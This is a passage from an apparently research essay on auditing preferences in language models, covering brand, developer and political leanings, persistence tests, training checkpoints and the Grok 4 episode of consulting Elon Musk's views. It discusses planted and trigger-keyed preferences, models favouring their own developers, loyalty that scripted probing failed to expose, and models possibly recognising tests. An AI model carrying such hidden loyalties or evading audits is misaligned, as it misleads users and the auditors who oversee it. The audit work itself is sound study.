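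The share of a preference that survives a neutrality request could still be informative, even if the contrast with a criterion isn't. The five models that Song and colleagues tested kept 94 to 103% of their preference after being told that the shop was unrelated to price. In the flight experiments, models kept an average of about 43% after being asked for independent advice, if the control rate there was zero. But the two tasks are hard to compare, because the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, which gave an impartial adviser an obvious reason to reject it. Song and colleagues' products met the same requirements and gave no similar reason. High retention also isn't limited to preferences that come entirely from the weights, since self-preference kept most of its strength although it depended on a line in the prompt.

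A fairer comparison would use equally good options and start with preferences of equal strength, as in the test suggested for Kelto. The researcher would also need to try several kinds of prompt, because the agent may respond differently to an order to favour a shop, a false claim about the shop's prices and a statement that the agent is the shop's employee.

The audits give a fairly clear warning against treating a preference as planted because it survives instructions to be neutral. All five of Song and colleagues' models kept more than 90% of a preference that probably nobody planted. Even if every planted preference did the same, a result above 90% would be no more likely for a planted preference than for an incidental one like these. Five models choosing between shops is a small sample, but the news and self-preference tests support the same conclusion.

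Some preferences look more suspicious because they benefit the model's developer. Gemini 1.5 Flash used Google's services most often in 8 of the 15 programming scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a suitable service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included good examples of its own services in the training data, whether or not it meant to influence the model. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also favoured Google over Amazon, so a developer's self-interest isn't needed to explain such a preference.

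The name a model is given in its system prompt could also cause a preference for a developer. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google for 97.9% of words when told it was ChatGPT, and for 10.0% when told it was Gemini. The preference would probably survive a request for fairness whether it was planted, incidental or due to the name, so changing the name is a better test. If the preference moves to the newly named developer, it isn't a fixed preference for the company that trained the model.

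## Audits of existing models under rewording, new tasks and new languages

If preferences in the weights resist challenges, ordinary models should keep theirs when a question is reworded. In one audit, three assistants kept recommending the same brands across hundreds of questions, but in another, models replaced much of their shortlist when "best" became "top". The difference depends partly on whether the new wording is a true paraphrase. "Recommend a running shoe brand" and "suggest a running shoe brand" are the same request, but "name a running shoe brand" is only a request for an example, so a model that names one brand and recommends another hasn't necessarily changed its preference.

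### Naming, recommending and picking a brand

Tapan Parikh tested this difference on 102 models in *How Language Models Learn Taste*. The questions covered 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, and included no details about the customer. In separate conversations, each model had to name a brand, choose one or recommend one, replying with only the name. In a fourth version, the model first gave an open recommendation, usually a list, and then had to say which brand it would pick.

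| Question | Answers that match the brand the model usually names | Categories where the models' most common brand changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 of 42 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 of 42 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 of 42 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 of 42 |

When asked an identical question, a model chose its usual brand only 89% of the time, so the baseline for the other rates is 89% rather than 100%. The percentages exclude replies that didn't commit to a brand, which made up 17% of replies in the two-step version.

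Models from different companies moved to the same new brands, so the changes weren't random. The most common answer went from Nike to Brooks, from Google to DuckDuckGo and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. The models agreed almost as much when recommending a brand as when naming one. The leading brand made up 76% of answers when models had to name one, and 60% to 69% for the other questions.

Asking an agent to name a shoe brand doesn't measure a preference. If a tester then rephrases the question as a request for advice, a strong lean towards Nike could weaken sharply, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the lean came from the prompt.

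True paraphrases had much less effect. When Parikh reworded the recommendation request in two ways for 14 of the models, the most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. This figure tracks only the favourite across the group, so individual models could have switched brands in ways that cancelled out. The answer format mattered more. When Parikh stopped asking for only the name, the most commonly recommended brand changed in 31% of categories, compared with 7% when models had to name a brand.

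### Tracing the shift through training

Parikh traced these picks through training using three open models whose developer publishes a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. A model that has only been pretrained can't reliably answer a request for advice, but it can complete a sentence. The pretrained version of Tulu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had therefore already linked Firefox with advice.

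To compare the stages on the same choice, Parikh asked every checkpoint which brand it would pick from a list of three: the brand that most models name, the brand that most models pick and a third brand. Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand came next. The table shows how often the commonly picked brand would be chosen over the commonly named one, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ.

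| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during DPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, left the rates roughly where DPO had put them.

Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's DPO pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The preferred answer named the commonly picked brand first in three cases and the rejected answer did so in one, too few to have produced these picks directly. DPO also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B chose pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO.

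Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judged the training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu's picks towards the brands GPT-4o favoured by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. But half of OLMo 3's pairs simply mark an answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model, and the OLMo models didn't clearly move towards the brands Qwen favoured, so the explanation is plausible for Tulu but unproven for the others.

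When the shift appears also depends on how it is measured. Parikh had OLMo 3 7B pick from lists that an earlier checkpoint had written, and sampled its answers instead of reading probabilities. The model chose the commonly picked brand 34% of the time before DPO, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 32B's direct recommendations had already shifted during supervised fine-tuning. DPO is the best candidate for the stage where the shift happens, but an auditor using only one of these measures could have attributed it to another stage.

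### Why two audits of rewording seem to disagree

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found stable preferences in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In March 2025, the researchers asked each model 207 questions on each of ten topics. The questions came from nine imagined types of user, such as budget-conscious or health-focused people. On average across topics, the brand or place that a model recommended most often was among the top five in 70% to 76% of its answers, depending on the model. Tesla appeared in about 90% of answers about electric cars, while Marriott appeared in 42.5% of DeepSeek's answers about hotels and 77.2% of GPT-4o's.

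Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took about 20 requests for products and services, such as "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), and reworded each in several ways. They tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with live web search. They measured overlap as Pouryousef and colleagues did for ads, dividing the number of brands in both sets by the number in either. If each set has five brands and the two share s of them, then

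overlap = s / (10 − s)

The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the measured overlaps into shared brands.

| Comparison | Overlap | Brands shared by two lists of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, same model | 0.50–0.61 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Same wording, other company's model | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Cosmetic rewording, such as "best" to "top" | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| Narrower request, or a new region or language | 0.14 | 1.2 |

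The different measures could explain most of the disagreement. If five-brand lists share one favourite but no other brands, the overlap between any two is only 1/9, or 0.11. A brand could therefore pass Rienecker and colleagues' test every time while the lists scored poorly on Jack and colleagues' test. Parikh's two-step conversations show a similar gap between measures. The brand a model usually names appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists, but the model picked it only 31% of the time.

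Rienecker and colleagues also didn't test matched paraphrases. Their figures average over 207 different questions per topic, so a brand scores 75% whether it appears in every answer to three-quarters of the questions and none to the rest, or in three-quarters of the answers to each question. They repeated the whole set five times and found nearly identical rankings, with correlations above 0.95 for laptops, but repeating the same questions doesn't show what happens when the wording changes.

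Random variation accounts for much of the instability that Jack and colleagues found. In lists of five brands, a cosmetic rewording replaces about 2.8, while repeating the same request replaces 1.2 to 1.7. This suggests that roughly half of the turnover would have happened without the rewording, though the comparison is inexact because the repeated runs used a different set of 50 requests. Some of the turnover may also be measurement error, because a brand counted only if two judging models both marked it as recommended, and their readings of the same answer overlapped by just 0.65 to 0.67.

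Some of the cosmetic rewordings also changed the question. "Compare top CRM tools" invites a list, while "which CRM should I use" invites a single pick, and Parikh's results suggest that this difference matters. A true paraphrase could therefore have a smaller effect than an overlap of 0.29 implies.

Web search is harder to account for because a new wording can bring up different results, as it can with the ads that tools return. Jack and colleagues think that search amplifies small changes in wording, but they didn't run their test with search switched off. Parikh's paraphrase test, which excluded a model that always answers from live search, found more stability. However, it tracked the favourite of a group of models, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

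Switching off search doesn't remove the random variation. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, sent six software requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, six times each, with search on and then off. The top recommendation changed between identical runs for four of the six requests in each condition. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to supply the same search results each time, use true paraphrases, and compare how often the top recommendation changes between paraphrases with how often it changes between identical runs.

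### When the task changes

The hotel chain a model seems to prefer depends on the task. All three models in Rienecker and colleagues' audit recommended Marriott most often. In Parikh's tests, Marriott was also the most common answer when models named or recommended a chain, but Hyatt was the most common when they had to pick from their own recommendations. In Kireyev's booking tasks, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemma3 27B all preferred Wyndham.

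These audits used different models, so the difference in their results may not be due to the task alone. They also measured different things, because the answer to an open question about hotels depends on which chains are well known and have a good reputation, whereas Kireyev measured a chain's appeal among comparable hotels. The same model could recommend Marriott in conversation and still give Wyndham the larger unexplained advantage when it books a room. Knowing a model's developer wouldn't help a tester predict its favoured chain, because the average correlation in brand preferences was 0.08 for models from the same company and 0.09 for models from different companies.

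Rewording a booking task can change the strength of a preference without reversing it. Kireyev tried four variations on six models, including a different data format and a request to reason before answering. The models kept favouring better reviews, and nearly all kept favouring lower prices. But the amount Phi-4 Mini would pay for one extra review point, at a typical rate of $250 a night, fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned first. A test that checked only the direction of the preference would miss this drop. Kireyev measured how the variations affected preferences for price and quality, so the results don't show whether the preference for Wyndham is equally stable.

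The clearest effect of a change of task comes from programming. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models write code that uses their own developer's cloud services. They designed 20 scenarios, such as translating text or storing files, in which several companies offer a suitable service. Ten of the models came from companies with a stake in one of these services, and three came from companies without one. For each of the ten, the researchers calculated

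provider bias = (model's use of its own provider) − (the three other models' use of that provider)

Without a comparison to other models, a service's popularity could look like favouritism. For example, if every model uses Google's service 60% of the time, Google's own model has a bias of zero.

When models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten had a statistically significant positive bias. The largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven of the ten then worked as agents, each building a ten-file project in which four files matched the earlier tasks. On those four files, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose to 39.2 points, Amazon's Nova Pro went from 12.2 to 30.8, and GPT-5.4 Mini went from 7.9 to 18.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had used Google's services less often than the comparison models in single answers, but as an agent its bias towards those services was 16.3 points.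 An auditor who tested only its single answers would have missed this preference, which users might encounter in practice.

One possible reason is that an agent's early choices influence its later ones. Each project also had four later files whose tasks didn't depend on the first choice of provider, such as translating or summarising text in a messaging project. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba in only 4.5% of first files, but when it did, Alibaba's services made up 77.8% of its choices in these later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's share of the later choices was 90.3%, though this could simply reflect a strong general preference for Google.

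Qwen's result suggests that an agent's first choice can influence its later ones, since the agent can read its earlier files when it writes the next one. An incidental preference, or even a chance decision, would then act much like an injected one for the rest of the project. The evidence isn't firm, because Qwen may have started with Alibaba only in scenarios where it favoured Alibaba throughout. Replacing the first file with an equivalent one for Amazon's service and checking whether the later files change would separate the two explanations. Catal and colleagues caution that their results don't reveal the cause of the bias or any intent behind it.

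The wording of the request also changed the size of the bias. In one version, the prompt listed documented alternatives from several providers. The list reduced Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51.0 points to 10.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6. All seven agents still had a positive bias when given the list.

A model that favours its developer in code may not do so everywhere. In Parikh's audit, Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. But Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

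Political preferences can also change with the task. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, first gave models a Swiss political questionnaire, then had them vote yes or no on 48 referendums based on the official summaries. On the questionnaire, the eight leading models in the comparison agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

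Some of the shift could come from differences between the two tests other than how concrete the questions were. The questionnaire allowed four levels of agreement, while the referendums allowed only yes or no. Barmettler compared the questionnaire answers with those of individual members of parliament, and the referendum answers with official party recommendations. The shift still shows that a lean measured on general statements may be a poor guide to decisions on particular cases, which are the kind an agent has to make.

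### When the language changes

Switzerland publishes its referendum material in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler could use official translations to test the effect of language. The share of referendums on which a model gave the same answer in all four languages ranged from 50% for Mistral Large to 98% for GPT-5.4.

Mistral's 50% is even less impressive than it looks. In German, it voted yes on only 8 of the 48 proposals, or one in six. If a model voted yes at random at that rate, independently in each language, it would give four matching answers with probability

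(5/6)⁴ + (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48

If Mistral said yes about equally rarely in the other languages, its agreement across languages was close to chance, and its habit of voting no made its views on individual proposals look more consistent than they were. For a model that votes yes half the time, chance agreement would be about 13%, so GPT-5.4's 98% shows that its answers carried over across languages. Mistral's result may partly reflect a weak grasp of Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak regularly.

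Other political tests also give conflicting results on how much language matters. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) compared five languages and found significant differences in only three models, on environmental protection and the welfare state. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that English produced the most left-libertarian answers in every model, while Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian produced more centrist or right-leaning ones. The choice of languages and the choice of questions may each explain part of the conflict. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Labat and colleagues that varied language and phrasing together and found that the effect of language depended on the question.

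Language had a much larger effect on open requests for brands. In *The Language Blind Spot*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three models with web search about 66 European brands in twelve languages, including questions about the leading companies in an industry and country. Moving from English to a brand's home language raised the share of answers that named the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands and 15 for international ones. Żatuchin works with Rankfor.AI, which sells tools for monitoring brands in AI answers, so independent replication would be valuable.

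Żatuchin's later study, on ChatGPT, separated the language of the question from the user's location. When a user in Oslo asked in Norwegian for accounting software, all six answers named the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta, and none named an international one. When the user asked in English over the same connection, ChatGPT named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave every time and Fiken once. When a user asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT mostly named German products and wrote about them in Turkish. The language influenced whether ChatGPT offered local products, and the location influenced which country they came from.

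A preference may have carried over despite these changes. Accounting software has to follow national tax rules, so a Norwegian product may be better for someone who asks in Norwegian. For project-management software, which has no such rules to follow, ChatGPT mainly named international products such as ClickUp and Asana in every language Żatuchin tested, including German, even though Germany has its own suppliers. Translating a request can therefore give the model information about the customer, as adding a budget would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in two of six English answers to a user in Estonia, ChatGPT wrote that the user was there and that tax rules favoured a local system, then recommended only foreign ones. Web search could also have contributed, because a Norwegian query may find more Norwegian pages.

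Giving the model a fixed list of options removes much of this ambiguity. When Chu and Hou asked openly for the five best sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in every English list but in at most 20% of Chinese ones. Yet when they offered identical products, one named EltaMD and nine with invented names, the models chose EltaMD every time in both languages. This was an easy test, because a model only had to recognise the one real name. A choice between two real brands, one better known in English and the other in Chinese, would show whether the preference itself changes with the language.

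## What a persistence test shows about where a preference came from

Suppose an agent keeps booking one hotel chain even after a tester asks it to be impartial. By Bayes' rule, how much this should change the tester's view of where the preference came from depends on how often preferences of each origin survive such a request and how common each origin was to begin with.

### From a test result to a probability

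Before the test, each possible origin has a probability, called its prior. Each origin also gives the result some chance of happening. The rule multiplies these two numbers for each origin, then divides by the total of the products for all the origins:

P(origin | result) = P(origin) · P(result | origin) / total

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of an origin once the tester knows the result.

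The rule is easier to follow with counts. Suppose 1,000 agents each seem to favour a hotel chain. The preference is injected in 500 of them, incidental in 450, planted and broad in 40, and planted and keyed in 10. These counts and the chances of survival in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Origin | Agents | Chance of surviving the request | Survive | Share of survivors | Collapse | Share of collapses |
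|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 500 | 5% | 25 | 6% | 475 | 82% |
| Incidental | 450 | 80% | 360 | 86% | 90 | 15% |
| Planted, broad | 40 | 80% | 32 | 8% | 8 | 1% |
| Planted, keyed | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.2% | 9 | 2% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 418 | | 582 | |

If the preference survives, the probability that it was injected falls from 50% to 6%, so the tester has good reason to think it is in the weights. But the test hardly helps show whether someone put it there, because broad planted preferences and incidental ones are equally likely to survive. Before the test there were 40 broad planted preferences for every 450 incidental ones, and among the survivors there are 32 for every 360, which is the same ratio.

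If the preference collapses, it was probably injected. The probability of a broad planted preference falls from 4% to 1.4%, but that of a keyed one rises from 1% to 1.5%. A tester who takes the collapse as an all-clear could therefore miss a keyed preference.

The 10% survival rate for keyed preferences is based on the assumption that the tester's own bookings usually lack the key. If those bookings kept the key, a keyed preference should survive about as often as a broad one.

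### Changing one assumption

The conclusion about injected preferences depends mainly on the 5% chance that such a preference survives. The flight experiments suggest that this figure could be much too low. After a customer asked for independent advice, five of the ten open models kept more than half of a preference that came from their prompt, assuming a control rate of zero. If that counts as survival, an injected preference has a 50% chance of surviving.

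With that one change, 250 injected preferences survive instead of 25, bringing the total number of survivors to 643. The probability that a surviving preference was injected rises from 6% to 39%. An incidental origin is still the most likely at 56%, but the tester has learned little from the test. The prompted beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' work often gave way under contradiction, which would support a survival rate below 50% for injected preferences. The right rate depends on the model, the prompt and the request.

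This assumption hardly affects the probability that a surviving preference was planted. Even if injected preferences never survived, broad planted ones would make up only 32 of the 393 survivors, or 8%. To reach a much higher probability, a tester needs either a challenge that planted and incidental preferences respond to differently, or evidence from outside the test, such as training data records.

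### A better test

A tester can improve on this by replacing the table's made-up numbers with measured ones and adding comparisons that distinguish better between the preference's possible origins.

**Removing the suspect context.** The tester should save everything the agent reads, including tool results and memory, and check which parts were in context when the agent chose. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend brands in 42 categories with web search available. It never searched, so search results can't explain its picks. The tester then reruns the same task, removing one source the agent did read at a time, first the stored notes, then the skill file, then the system prompt. If the preference disappears, putting the text back should restore it. The customer's request should stay the same throughout, in case it contains a key.

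**Both kinds of preference should face equally strong challenges.** In *Just Ask for a Table*, four different customer requests cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to between 1.0% and 20.1%, depending on the request. If one researcher challenges injected preferences with a comparison table and another challenges planted ones with a polite appeal for fairness, the planted ones will look more persistent whether or not they are.

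The tester can use the suspect model to calibrate the challenge. Suppose the model picks the suspect chain in 80% of choices between equally good hotels. The tester writes a prompt that makes it pick a different, comparable chain 80% of the time, then makes the same request for impartiality with and without that prompt. Repeating this with several kinds of prompt gives a measured survival rate for prompted preferences to replace the 5%. Preferences that the model shares with models from unrelated companies can stand in for incidental ones. The rate for planted preferences is harder to get, because someone has to train a copy of the model with a planted preference.

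**A persistence test should include a control model.** *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) shows how to do this when no clean copy of the model exists. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had language models score how favourable each answer was. Some models are more favourable to every company and some stories are less damaging, so a plain average would mislead. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed stories about that company, after allowing for differences between models, stories, prompts and the language models that scored the answers.

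On a scale where 1 is complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear favouritism. Other companies' models discussed the same stories, so the mildness of a particular story can't explain the result.

The controls still don't show why the models do this. Finke and Casper consider three possibilities: the company intended it, the company caused it by accident, or the model developed a goal of protecting its maker's reputation. In the terms used here, the first could be planted or injected. The second could be incidental, or it could come from a prompt written for some other purpose. The third would usually be incidental, though it might depend on a prompt that tells the model who made it. For all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial.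 This might be due to progress, chance, or newer models recognising that they are being tested.

Testers need a control for the favoured party as much as one for the model, and they have to guess the party correctly. Lamerton and Roger tried five scripted techniques on their loyal models, including direct questioning and writing the opening of the model's answer for it. None of the techniques exposed the loyalty when the questions drew on the activating condition but not the politician's identity. When the questions drew on the identity but not the condition, the best result was exposing the loyalty in 17% of 30 attempts.

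Measuring retention precisely takes many repeated runs. In the first example of retention, the agent picked its chain 80% of the time normally and 65% after the request, against a control rate of 50%, so its retention was 0.5. If each of those rates came from 100 independent trials, the 95% interval around 0.5 would run from about 0.12 to 0.88, so the preference might have nearly vanished or barely weakened. With 1,000 trials per condition, the interval would shrink to about 0.38 to 0.62.

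All the conditions should run over the same period, because a company can change a model without changing its name. *Just Ask for a Table* measured a sponsored rate of 45% for GPT-4o, while the original study's fitted equation implied about 71%. The researchers think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had updated the model in between. If a tester ran the baseline before such an update and the challenge after it, the drop would look like an effect of the challenge. Jack and colleagues reduced this risk in their repeated runs by completing them within a day and alternating between models and settings.

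**Related challenges provide less evidence than independent ones.** Suppose the preference survives five differently worded requests for impartiality. The five requests may all succeed or fail for the same reason. For example, 5% of injected instructions may be broad enough to survive every such request, while the rest survive none. If trained preferences also survive either all the requests or none, at the rates in the table, then surviving five requests is no more informative than surviving one, and the probability that the preference was injected stays at 6%. A tester who treated the requests as independent and multiplied the table's survival rates would wrongly put that probability at about one in a million.

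Real challenges will fall between these extremes. To allow for this, Jack and colleagues resampled whole groups of related prompts when they calculated their margins of error. The 95% interval for the overlap between cosmetic rewordings was then 0.22 to 0.36, still well below the overlap for identical requests. A tester would usually learn more from one neutrality request, one change of domain and one context removal than from three versions of the same request.

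If the developer has saved training checkpoints, comparing them can help narrow down the cause of a preference that is absent after pretraining but present after a later stage. More checkpoints narrow it further. For Parikh's three models with a checkpoint for every stage, the comparison pointed to preference optimization. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had only a base and a final checkpoint. The final model chose the commonly recommended brand over the commonly named one 79% of the time, up from 58% for the base model, so later training changed the preference, but the comparison can't identify which stage did.

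A developer can go further by fine-tuning each pretrained model on the data originally used for another model with different biases, a method that *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) calls cross-tuning. A bias that stays with the pretrained model came from pretraining, and one that moves with the data came from fine-tuning. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds to see how much a bias varied by chance. Across 32 cognitive biases, pretraining was the main cause, and the seed added a little variation.

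Comparing checkpoints shows at what stage of training a preference appeared, but planted and incidental preferences can appear at the same stage. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at who supplied the data or rewards for that stage, and why.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The persistence test can be tried on a real case, Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views, which users noticed within days of the model's release in July 2025. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views.

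The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt (Willison 2025, *Grok*). He asked Grok which side it supported and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". A tester who ran each condition only once could have mistaken this variation for the effect of a challenge.

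The system prompt was the obvious cause to check first. Willison got Grok to print it, along with the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt did tell Grok to look for sources representing all sides when a question was controversial, which is close to asking for neutrality, but the behaviour had persisted anyway. On this evidence, a tester would have thought the cause was more likely to be in the weights.

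When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran a range of searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok didn't refer to Musk when asked about the best type of mango. Willison's new wording no longer asked for Grok's own opinion, which seems to have been part of the condition that set off the search for Musk's views. The preference therefore behaved like one keyed to a trigger, although there is no sign that anyone chose the trigger. A tester who only reworded the question might instead have called the preference fragile and suspected injected text.

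xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. When someone asked what Grok thought, the company wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that it was xAI's model, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI's remedy was a new line in the system prompt, telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a follow-up post, Willison (2025) records a second edit, which told Grok not to search the web or X when a question concerned its own identity or preferences.

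xAI didn't present the prompt as the whole cure. Two days earlier, The Decoder reports, it had added a note to the prompt saying that following its developers' public remarks was not the policy it wanted, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company evidently thought that at least part of the cause lay in the weights.

A tester who knew only that the behaviour stopped after a new instruction would have found in the table an 82% chance that it was injected and a 15% chance that it was incidental. If xAI's account is right, concluding that it was injected would have been wrong, because a line in the prompt had suppressed a tendency that came mostly from training.

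The mistake would be to apply the table's survival rates to a much stronger challenge. The instruction to consult all sides was general and had failed. The new one named Musk and specified what Grok should do instead. Suppose a targeted instruction like this suppresses 80% of incidental and broad planted preferences, and the other rates stay the same. After a collapse, the probabilities are 54% injected, 41% incidental, 4% planted and broad, and 1% planted and keyed. These are nearly the same as before the test, so the tester would have learned almost nothing from the collapse.

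It is also uncertain how well the edit worked, because neither Willison nor The Decoder measured how often Grok consulted Musk before and after it. The evidence that the behaviour stopped comes mainly from xAI itself.

xAI had an interest in describing the behaviour as an accident, but there is some independent support for its account. Willison had guessed at the same mechanism four days earlier. The reasoning displayed in his run also fits, since Grok noted that it had no personal opinions and then turned to Musk's. On the other side, Finke and Casper cite an earlier episode in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt concerning sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. With that history, a tester in July 2025 could reasonably have started with a high prior for an injected preference.

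The case is also hard to classify, because the table assumes that each preference has a single origin, and here both the prompt and the weights may have been necessary. The system prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. The model had learned in training that Musk owns xAI, and the search tool supplied his opinions. If any one of these had been missing, the behaviour might not have appeared.

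Removing the context one piece at a time would have helped more than adding instructions. A tester with access to the model could have deleted the line about xAI, or told the model that another company had built it, as Lehr and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If Grok had then looked up the other company's owner, the cause would have been a general habit of deferring to its maker, whereas if it had still looked up Musk, the cause would have been something more specific to him. Neither Willison nor The Decoder reports such a test.

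Grok's answers favoured Musk again in November 2025, after the release of Grok 4.1. AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) describes a reporter's attempts to find the limits of this favouritism. Grok chose Musk over Kyle Schwarber, one of baseball's leading hitters, to bat at a decisive moment, and also chose Musk over seven other players. When the reporter replaced Musk with Mark Zuckerberg, Grok chose Schwarber. This small control suggests that Grok favoured Musk in particular, not technology executives in general.

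Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", by which he meant that users had worded their questions to provoke absurd praise. If so, the users' wording injected the answers, but that doesn't easily explain why a question of the same form produced no such praise for Zuckerberg. The public system prompt still included the note about a promised fix to the underlying model. But Grok 4.1 was a newer model, and praising Musk is different from consulting his views, so the two episodes may have had different causes.
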